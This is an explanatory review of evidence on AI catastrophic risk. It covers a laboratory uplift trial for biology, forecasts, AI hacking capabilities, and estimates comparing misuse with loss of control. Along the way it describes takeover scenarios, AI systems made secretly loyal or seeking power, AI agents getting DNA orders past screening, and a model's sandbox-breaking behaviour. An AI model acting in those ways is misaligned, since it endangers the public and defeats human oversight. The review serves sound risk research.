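A trial of this kind can show what access to a particular set of models does for a typical beginner, because random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects. Applying the result to an attack is harder. The trial was easier than an attack in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified. But an attacker could take longer than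 eight weeks, practice with the models and work at night. The danger also comes mostly from a few unusually able and persistent people, and an average is a poor guide to what they could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also covers only one of Righetti's six factors, success in the laboratory.

Righetti, a senior author of the trial, discusses its lessons in an article for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. He writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, but that this one still suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running, so its result was out of date almost immediately. He proposes at least two such trials a year, to check whether the benchmarks that companies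 run on every model can be trusted. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than raising money.

### How the forecasters responded

Before anyone outside the trial knew the result, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

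Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

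A fall of a third is small for a result that surprised almost everyone, and the result may not have caused all of it. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts, and their answers moved closer together. Before the trial, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen to the forecasts if someone repeated the trial with newer models and found a larger effect. The table below compares these answers with those from the first survey.

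| Survey | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.3% |
| First | AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| First | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First | The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |
| Second | None, before the trial result | 0.3% |
| Second | None, after the trial result | 0.2% |
| Second | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
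| Second | A new trial finds that half of participants succeed | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. This makes sense if beginners account for only part of the risk. Suppose they contribute 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, and the rest comes from accidents, states and trained biologists whom the new models don't help. Making beginners five times as dangerous raises their part to 0.5 points and the total to 0.7%. The forecasters did not report reasoning this way, but their median is consistent with beginners accounting for a third of the original risk.

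The two surveys also agree where their questions are most alike. One group put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, and the other put it at 1.3% if half of a trial's participants completed the core tasks. They differ mainly over how well a written test predicts performance in the laboratory. The first group put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written test, about the same as if it enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. After the trial, it is difficult to defend treating those two abilities as equivalent.

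### Do test scores say anything about attacks?

Sceptics had warned against this equivalence before the trial. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research then available and concluded that it didn't support popular fears. In an early and widely discussed study, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by RAND and OpenAI, with 45 and 100 participants respectively, included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker still has to obtain equipment and materials, make the agent and release it, and no study had linked better information to success at those later steps.

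Newer models still show a gap between results on paper and results in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares results from uplift studies since 2023, including a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times. Participants in the Active Site trial could use the same model but gained no measurable advantage on the core tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, draws a similar contrast. In a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

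Scientists at SecureBio have replied that the barrier in the laboratory is lower than it looks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with RAND researchers to re-examine the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations. In the DNA task, 12 people in the AI group had succeeded. The original analysis implied that 56 people had chosen the right materials, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 56, or 21%. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 had reached the bench with a plan that could work, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%.

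This matters because better models may help with one kind of failure more than the other. If beginners fail because they lack manual skill, a better chatbot may not help much. If they fail because the chatbot gave them bad advice, the next model may fix the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have managed the practical work with good ones, a weakness of the reanalysis that Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 29 may already have been more careful than the rest, so 41% is best read as an upper limit.

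Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so it is unwise to rely on attackers' inexperience to protect the public. One result of the trial supports their argument. More than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

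Beginners may also need less skill if machines do the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology and software, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot and getting DNA orders past a screening system. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. A real robot that followed one model's instructions also assembled DNA correctly. Peppin and colleagues' objection still applies in part, since assembling DNA is one step among many and few amateurs own such a robot.

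Some attackers already use AI for other weapons. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to help design explosives. This answers the doubt that terrorists would bother with such tools, but it does not show that the tools made the group more dangerous.

The sceptics were right that a benchmark score can't be turned directly into a probability of attack. But the reply undermines the claim that failure in the laboratory in 2025 is a reason to expect failure later. On the present evidence, bad advice caused a substantial part of that failure, and it is becoming less of a problem.

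### Biology results from later in 2026

AI companies have become more worried in their own assessments. In June 2026, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use its Claude Mythos 5 model to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. By September, outside reviewers at MCNAIR note, the company was treating several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Anthropic's assessments now focus on a higher threshold, whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The lower classification determines which safeguards a model needs, and a cautious company may apply it before any laboratory trial has shown that the model gives such help.

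Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, by having teams use it in two demanding research exercises with 16 participants each. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company doesn't say what result would have changed its mind. Without such a rule, each new model can improve slightly on the last without ever triggering a decision.

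The participants' statements about what they could have done alone are also weaker evidence than results from a comparison group. The MCNAIR reviewers ask Anthropic for more trials with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

Reflection, another developer, reports a more reassuring result in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model, and Reflection concluded that neither gave material uplift. The evidence is thin because the trial was small, one participant's result was far from the others', and nobody carried out the plans. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection acknowledges the first three limits and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

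The Active Site trial still appears to be the largest published test of beginners in a laboratory, but it used models that are now more than a year old. The forecasters in the second survey expected that only 7% of the group using AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may prove too low, since the forecasters in the first survey were wrong by at least five years about the virology test. Nearly everything researchers have learned since the trial suggests that the risk is higher than the 0.2% estimated after it. Finding out how much higher would require a laboratory trial of current models, and it would take an uplift of about five times to raise the median estimate to 0.7%.

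In October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a grant that should supply some of the missing evidence, by funding a study of how well benchmark scores predict ability in real biology laboratories. Some people expect events to move faster than the research. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September that he expected AI to make a sudden leap in biology like the one it had just made in hacking, and possibly a real bioweapon incident, both within a year.

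### The leap in hacking

Hausenloy was referring to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the company gave it to a group of organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before attackers learned of the flaws.

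Independent tests matter here because a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described it as a step up from earlier models, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

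In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence it could find. It concluded that the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because the organizations with access had reported many more flaws than usual but had also spent much more on looking for them.

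Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe followed its release. That is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but very weak evidence against a smaller rise in risk. If the release had increased the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 5% a year, the chance of three months without one would still have been about 99%.

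Newer models have since improved on Mythos Preview's successors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Because these flaws were already public, a model could do well partly by remembering them. A Mozilla engineer's account is better evidence of practical use. The engineer says Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on measures of flaws found in scans of the Firefox browser. The engineer also says each round of repairs has left fewer flaws to find, which is the effect Anthropic hoped for when it gave defenders a head start.

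Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. To estimate risk from the test results, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how often attackers will defeat Fable's safeguards, gain access to Mythos through theft or deception, or wait for a less guarded model to become as capable.

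Test scores deserve more weight in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, as one did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, and a beginner may misread good advice. The cybersecurity tests leave uncertain how a model would perform against defenders who are watching for it and have similar tools.

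## Which do people think likelier, misuse or loss of control?

Trials of AI assistance can show how dangerous misuse is becoming, but not whether it is more dangerous than loss of control. Ranking the two requires estimates of both for the same severity and period, which few people have made. Those who have tend to think misuse is more likely to cause limited disasters or lasting misery. Those most worried about AI think loss of control is much more likely to cause human extinction, while sceptics see little difference. Overall, the estimates put people about as likely as AI systems to seize power permanently.

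### A survey of researchers in 2020

In August 2020, a group of researchers surveyed people who worked on AI safety and governance. They wrote to 135 people and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

- a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
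- several AI systems learn during training to seek influence, and people permanently lose theirs;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence over the future;
- people fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI;
- people misuse AI in some other way.

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Misuse therefore seemed about as likely as any one kind of misalignment. But three of the five involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%.

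That total may depend heavily on which scenarios were listed. Someone with no opinion who divided 100% equally among the six options would also give the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%. The mean answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to an equal share of one-sixth. Respondents did have strong opinions. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, but their disagreements seem to have roughly cancelled out. If the list had contained three kinds of misuse and one kind of misalignment, misuse might have received the higher total.

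The respondents were not confident in their answers either, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). The definition of the event was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently, even a nuclear war that a better AI system would have prevented. The survey took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that specialists had no common ranking even then.

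### Extinction by cause

A later exercise asked for the probability of each cause directly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, all of them specialists, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. One of the participants suggested a survey that divided the possible outcomes by cause. These are the median probabilities for the harmful outcomes by 2100:

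| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, at least halves the population without causing extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
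| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The worried group thought AI was 24 times as likely as people to cause extinction deliberately. The sceptics gave misuse the highest probability of the three causes, but only by a small margin. The published ratios between the two groups' medians imply that the sceptics' figures before rounding were about 0.028% for misuse, 0.015% for intentional extinction by AI and 0.01% for unintended extinction. By these figures, misuse is about as likely as the other two causes combined. The group had only 11 people, so one changed answer could reverse that order.

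The two groups differ much less about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever want to kill people can still accept that some people want to. The groups' median estimates for extinction through misuse differ by a factor of about 18, while those for intentional extinction by AI differ by a factor of 800. Most of the disagreement about extinction is therefore about loss of control.

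Both groups ranked misuse higher for outcomes that leave most people alive but with "very low well-being", meaning that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 in 2020–22. The example given for misuse is a global surveillance state. The sceptics thought such a future was more likely than the worried group did, perhaps because they thought extinction so unlikely.

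Adding up the medians gives a rough overall ranking, leaving out the fourth row because it combines causes. The worried group's medians add up to 2.5% for misuse and 16% for the other causes, while the sceptics' add up to about 4% for misuse and about 2.5% for the other causes. The unintended outcomes include accidents that are not really loss of control. The two groups ranked the risks differently even though they answered the same questions about the same period.

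### Seizures of power

An attacker who uses AI to kill many people and a ruler who uses it to take over a country are both misusing it, but an estimate of one risk is little help in judging the other. A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, because it would drastically limit humanity's prospects even without killing everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues used a narrower definition in their main question, covering only extinction and an almost complete, lasting collapse of the economy or population. Definitions like this make misuse look less important because they leave out permanent dictatorship, one of the worst things people might use AI to bring about.

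In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that people should worry "likely substantially more" about the misuse of AI to seize power than about its misuse for destruction. The long essay, published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026), also discusses AI systems that turn against people, as well as economic and indirect effects.

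That sentence compares two kinds of misuse, so it does not rank misuse above loss of control. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. The essay gives no probability for any of these dangers. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% the previous September, but that figure is for the future of AI as a whole.

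He worries about seizures of power mainly because rulers today depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders they find inhumane, while AI systems might obey such orders. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, makes a similar argument. In *46*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked him how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson answered 10%, called the number "very made up", and added that his probability of an AI takeover was roughly the same.

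Davidson explained how he arrived at the figure. He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person), and that their chief executives will face few effective checks. He is less sure that anyone in charge would do something as extreme as training AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. He also doubts that such loyalties could easily spread to the military's many separate systems. He suggested giving two uncertain steps a probability of about 40% each, which multiply to 16%. He then said his estimate should perhaps be higher, because either a company or a head of state could carry out a coup, and the probabilities of the two partly add up.

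Davidson's two estimates are therefore too close and too rough to show which risk is greater. They are also for events of different sizes, since a coup in one country is smaller than an AI takeover of the world. The coup estimate covers only the United States, but Davidson thinks AI is worryingly likely to be used to cement power in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia. His probability that people will use AI to take or entrench power in at least one major country would presumably be well above 10%, which would make misuse likelier than loss of control.

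A tie is less surprising when the two dangers are broken into steps. An AI takeover requires that people build superhuman AI, that the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and that it succeeds in taking power. For an AI-enabled coup, people must build superhuman AI, a small group must control it, and it must take power for that group. The first step is the same, so the ranking depends on whether such AI is more likely to be misaligned or controlled by a few people, and on which kind of takeover would be more likely to succeed.

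*AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also suggests that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover, so the two risks may not be equally important even if they are equally likely. However, the post notes that many of the same precautions help with both. For example, an audit for hidden goals in an AI system could also discover that someone had made the system secretly loyal to themselves.

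### A blogger who ranks misuse first

Matthew Adelstein, who writes the blog Bentham's Bulldog, thinks misaligned AI is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than other uses of AI are. He puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%, a figure he defended on the podcast Doom Debates in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). He puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%.

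The 2.6% is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Adelstein gives a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training methods will leave it dangerously misaligned, and a 30% chance that researchers will then fail to fix the problem. He adds a 40% chance that people won't shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could then kill or disempower everyone:

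0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The result depends heavily on the two 30% figures. If both were 50%, the product would be 7.2% and the gap between the two risks would almost disappear. The podcast's host objected that the calculation might be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy that Righetti warned his reviewers about.

Adelstein offers no similar calculation for the 8%. His ranking therefore compares a number calculated in five steps with what seems to be an overall impression, and people often get different answers from the two methods. A fairer comparison would also divide misuse into steps, or use an overall impression for both. His 8% also covers more than misuse in the narrow sense, since it is for every other way using AI might lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

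Few individuals estimate the two risks separately, although the AI researcher Paul Christiano has also broken his estimate down by cause. More often, people put a number on only one. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high. He gives 1% to 40% as an example and lists human coups among the other existential dangers, without a number. Davidson's 10% for a coup falls within that range, so it could be higher or lower than the takeover risk MacAskill has in mind.

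### Why most other comparisons fail

A misuse estimate from one source is hard to compare with a loss-of-control estimate from another, because the two usually cover different periods and severities. Misuse estimates are usually for a single year and for thousands or millions of deaths, because researchers base them on crimes and epidemics that could happen soon. Estimates of loss of control usually cover decades or a century, and the outcome is the death or disempowerment of everyone. The periods are fairly easy to convert, but converting the severities requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger, and there are almost no data on that.

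As an illustration, take the 1.5% that the Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts gave for an epidemic in 2028 that people cause and that kills more than 100,000 people, if AI can match a top team of virologists. Suppose that the risk stays at 1.5% a year, that the years are independent, and that all of it comes from misuse, although the experts' figure includes accidents. Over ten years it comes to

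1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%

Next, suppose that the question is about 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity. That is 8,000 times as many deaths. If the probability of exceeding a death toll falls with the square root of the toll, the 14% has to be divided by the square root of 8,000, which is about 89. If it falls in proportion to the toll, the 14% has to be divided by 8,000:

| How the probability falls | More than 100,000 deaths in ten years | More than 800 million deaths in ten years |
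|---|---|---|
| With the square root of the death toll | 14% | 0.16% |
| In proportion to the death toll | 14% | 0.002% |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 90, though both start from the same estimate. Both rules are simple, and neither is obviously wrong. Under the square-root rule, a disaster with ten times as many deaths is about a third as likely, while under the proportional rule it is a tenth as likely.

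Both misuse estimates can be compared with estimates of loss of control. The worried group's 12% for intentional extinction by AI comes to about 1.6% per decade if spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. That is higher than either misuse estimate, so someone who accepted it would rank loss of control as likelier under either rule. The sceptics' 0.015% comes to about 0.002% per decade. On that figure, misuse would be about 80 times as likely as loss of control under the square-root rule and about equally likely under the proportional one.

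More generally, for anyone who puts the ten-year probability of loss of control on this scale between 0.002% and 0.16%, the choice of rule determines whether misuse or loss of control ranks as likelier. No past case can show which rule is right, because no deliberate epidemic has come close to killing 800 million people. Forecasters' doubts about very large epidemics of human origin, which Righetti took into account, are some reason to expect a steep decline, but they are judgments by people who have never seen such an event.

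Spreading the loss-of-control estimates evenly over time is also doubtful. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. So the worried group probably expected more than an even share of the danger to fall in the next few decades, and the sceptics less.

Another difficulty is that loss of control may not follow either rule. Someone who held all of the worried group's medians would think that an AI catastrophe that killed at least half of humanity had about a three in four chance of killing everyone. The same calculation for the sceptics gives about one in twenty. The sceptics seem to picture a series of disasters of which the largest are the rarest, as with wars and epidemics. The worried group seems to picture an opponent that would not stop after killing half of humanity. Extrapolating from small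 accidents with AI to that kind of catastrophe would make little sense.

### How the ranking changes with severity

A team that entered an essay competition in 2023 modeled misuse and loss of control at two levels of severity. Assuming that people develop AGI by 2070, the team estimated a 26% probability of an AGI-related global catastrophe, based on forecasts from Metaculus and a model of when AGI might arrive. It then considered 16 scenarios, which differed in how intense the competition was, how fast AI improved, how many leading systems there were and whether they were aligned. For each scenario, it estimated how much of the risk came from loss of control and how often humanity would fail to recover.

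| Outcome, if people develop AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Any global catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| A catastrophe from which humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The team estimated that other causes were almost twice as likely as loss of control to cause a catastrophe, but about equally likely to cause a permanent one. It expected humanity to recover from most engineered pandemics and nuclear wars, but from only about a third of loss-of-control disasters. These estimates are judgments, and "other causes" include accidents as well as misuse. One critic replied that ordinary defenses against epidemics should also work against an epidemic made with AI. The team answered that an attacker with AI might create very unusual pathogens, and that attackers would have a large advantage over defenders.

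The evidence for ranking misuse above loss of control is strongest for limited harm over a short period. In the next few years, misuse is probably more likely than loss of control to cause a disaster that kills thousands of people, and perhaps one that kills a million. Criminals and spies already use AI in attacks, while loss of control on that scale would require AI systems that can defeat attempts to stop them. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study also ranked misuse higher. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and misalignment about 17%. But the difference is small, and many of those experts may have been thinking of financial losses.

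The worried group thinks loss of control is likelier than misuse to cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics give the two nearly equal probabilities. A plausible reason for the worried group's ranking is that very few human attackers want everyone to die, themselves included, whereas an AI system that treated people as an obstacle might have a reason to leave no survivors. The sceptics reply that killing every human being would be extremely difficult, which lowers both probabilities.

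If permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, estimates for misuse are at least close to those for loss of control. Davidson gives the two about the same probability, and Adelstein considers the wider group of human-directed catastrophes much likelier than loss of control. Neither gives an end date, so their rankings can't be tied to a particular decade.

The ranking is least certain for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people within the next ten or twenty years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a halving of the population, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of a tenth of humanity. Both questions combined misuse with AI acting on its own, so the answers don't show how much of that risk the panelists attributed to each cause.

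## Why do individuals' ratings run from under 1% to over 99%?

Most public figures who warn about AI or dismiss the warnings give a single number, their p(doom). The published numbers range from below 0.01% to above 99.9%, largely because people are answering different questions.

### How the term spread

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined "p(doom)" in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler was a sceptic, and a year later he warned in another comment that an organization asking for money to save the world was a poor source for estimates of doom. For more than a decade, mostly AI safety researchers and their readers used the term. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with making it popular. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after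 OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that the technology was becoming more dangerous.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from existing models low.

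Other writers soon changed the forecast. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, replaced "within the next decade" with "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied risk per year. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", although Hubinger's point was that nobody yet had a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. By December, L'Express credited the 10% to Jacob Coxon, a colleague of Hubinger's whose resignation had prompted the post.

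### Ten ratings

The table gives ratings from across the range. "Not stated" means people quote the rating without that information. The figures for Yampolskiy and Musk are undated, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeated similar ones in September 2026.

| Person | Rating | Date | Event | Horizon | Is misuse included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or more | Undated | Not stated | 100 years | Not stated |
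| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Over 95% | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% | October 2026 | Humans are no longer around | 10 years | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | About 20% | July 2023 | "It turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Yes |
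| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | June 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Not stated |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | Depends on the definition of doom | Not stated | Yes |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated |

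Only three of the ten ratings specify a time period, and only two clearly include deliberate harm by people. Bengio's rating combined a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade with a more than 50% chance that either AI itself or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, which is higher than his rating, so he presumably allowed for some chance that humanity would avoid catastrophe even then. Aaronson counts every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes.

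LeCun gives his figure alongside the claim that doom from AI is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. But the chance of such an impact in any one century is far below 0.01%, so the claim and the figure don't match. More recently, according to Axios, he called any guess a wild one and said that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which someone who put the risk from AI at 0.5% could also believe.

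### One person with five answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, tried to clear up this confusion about his own views in April 2023. He published a post that gave separate probabilities for different versions of the question:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
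| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| AI takes over, including later systems that AI builds | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful" here means able to make human labor obsolete. The ten-year period starts when someone builds such a system, so the answers don't depend much on whether that happens in 2027 or 2060.

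The 9-point difference between 20% and 11% matters most for misuse, because it covers futures in which most people die but no AI takeover is responsible. Those deaths would presumably include some from wars and attacks that people carry out with AI, so human conflict could account for nearly half of Christiano's risk of mass death. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, this 9%, and another 15% for futures that go permanently wrong without either a takeover or mass death, such as a lasting dystopia.

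Any of the five answers could be called Christiano's p(doom), and the highest is about four times the lowest. A newspaper headline a few days after the post gave his figure as 50%, and public lists of ratings still use that number. Christiano wrote that readers should treat the answers as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new. Only the 15% was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend relying even on that.

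His more recent warning doesn't include a probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is more urgent than the 2023 post, but nobody can say how much his probabilities have risen.

### What counts as doom

People whose p(doom) figures differ widely can still give similar odds of extinction by a given date. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his p(doom) at 12% in August 2025 and the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A reader who discussed these figures in a comment on Christiano's post gave 60% for doom, five times Buterin's figure, but only 10% for extinction by 2050. The reader expects most of the danger to come after 2050 or to leave survivors.

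Some definitions are much broader. If AI took over the rest of the reachable universe but left people to live comfortably in the solar system, that could count as an existential catastrophe, although few people would call it doom. One writer on LessWrong argued that someone could therefore consistently give 20% for doom and more than 90% for existential catastrophe. Another reports meeting people who think AI might kill nearly everyone but who give a p(doom) of about zero because they think it would keep a few thousand humans alive.

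The largest test of how wording affects such answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. The researchers put one of three questions about extinction to each participant who was asked about it:

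| Event | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The third event is narrower than the first, because AI advances could also cause extinction through misuse. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction through AI advances in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. No individual was inconsistent, since nobody saw more than one version, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians exaggerate the effect, because people like round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only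 about three percentage points. But the same two medians appeared in 2022, so the pattern is probably not an accident.

It would be natural to estimate the risk from misuse by subtracting the third answer from the first. Here that gives minus five points.

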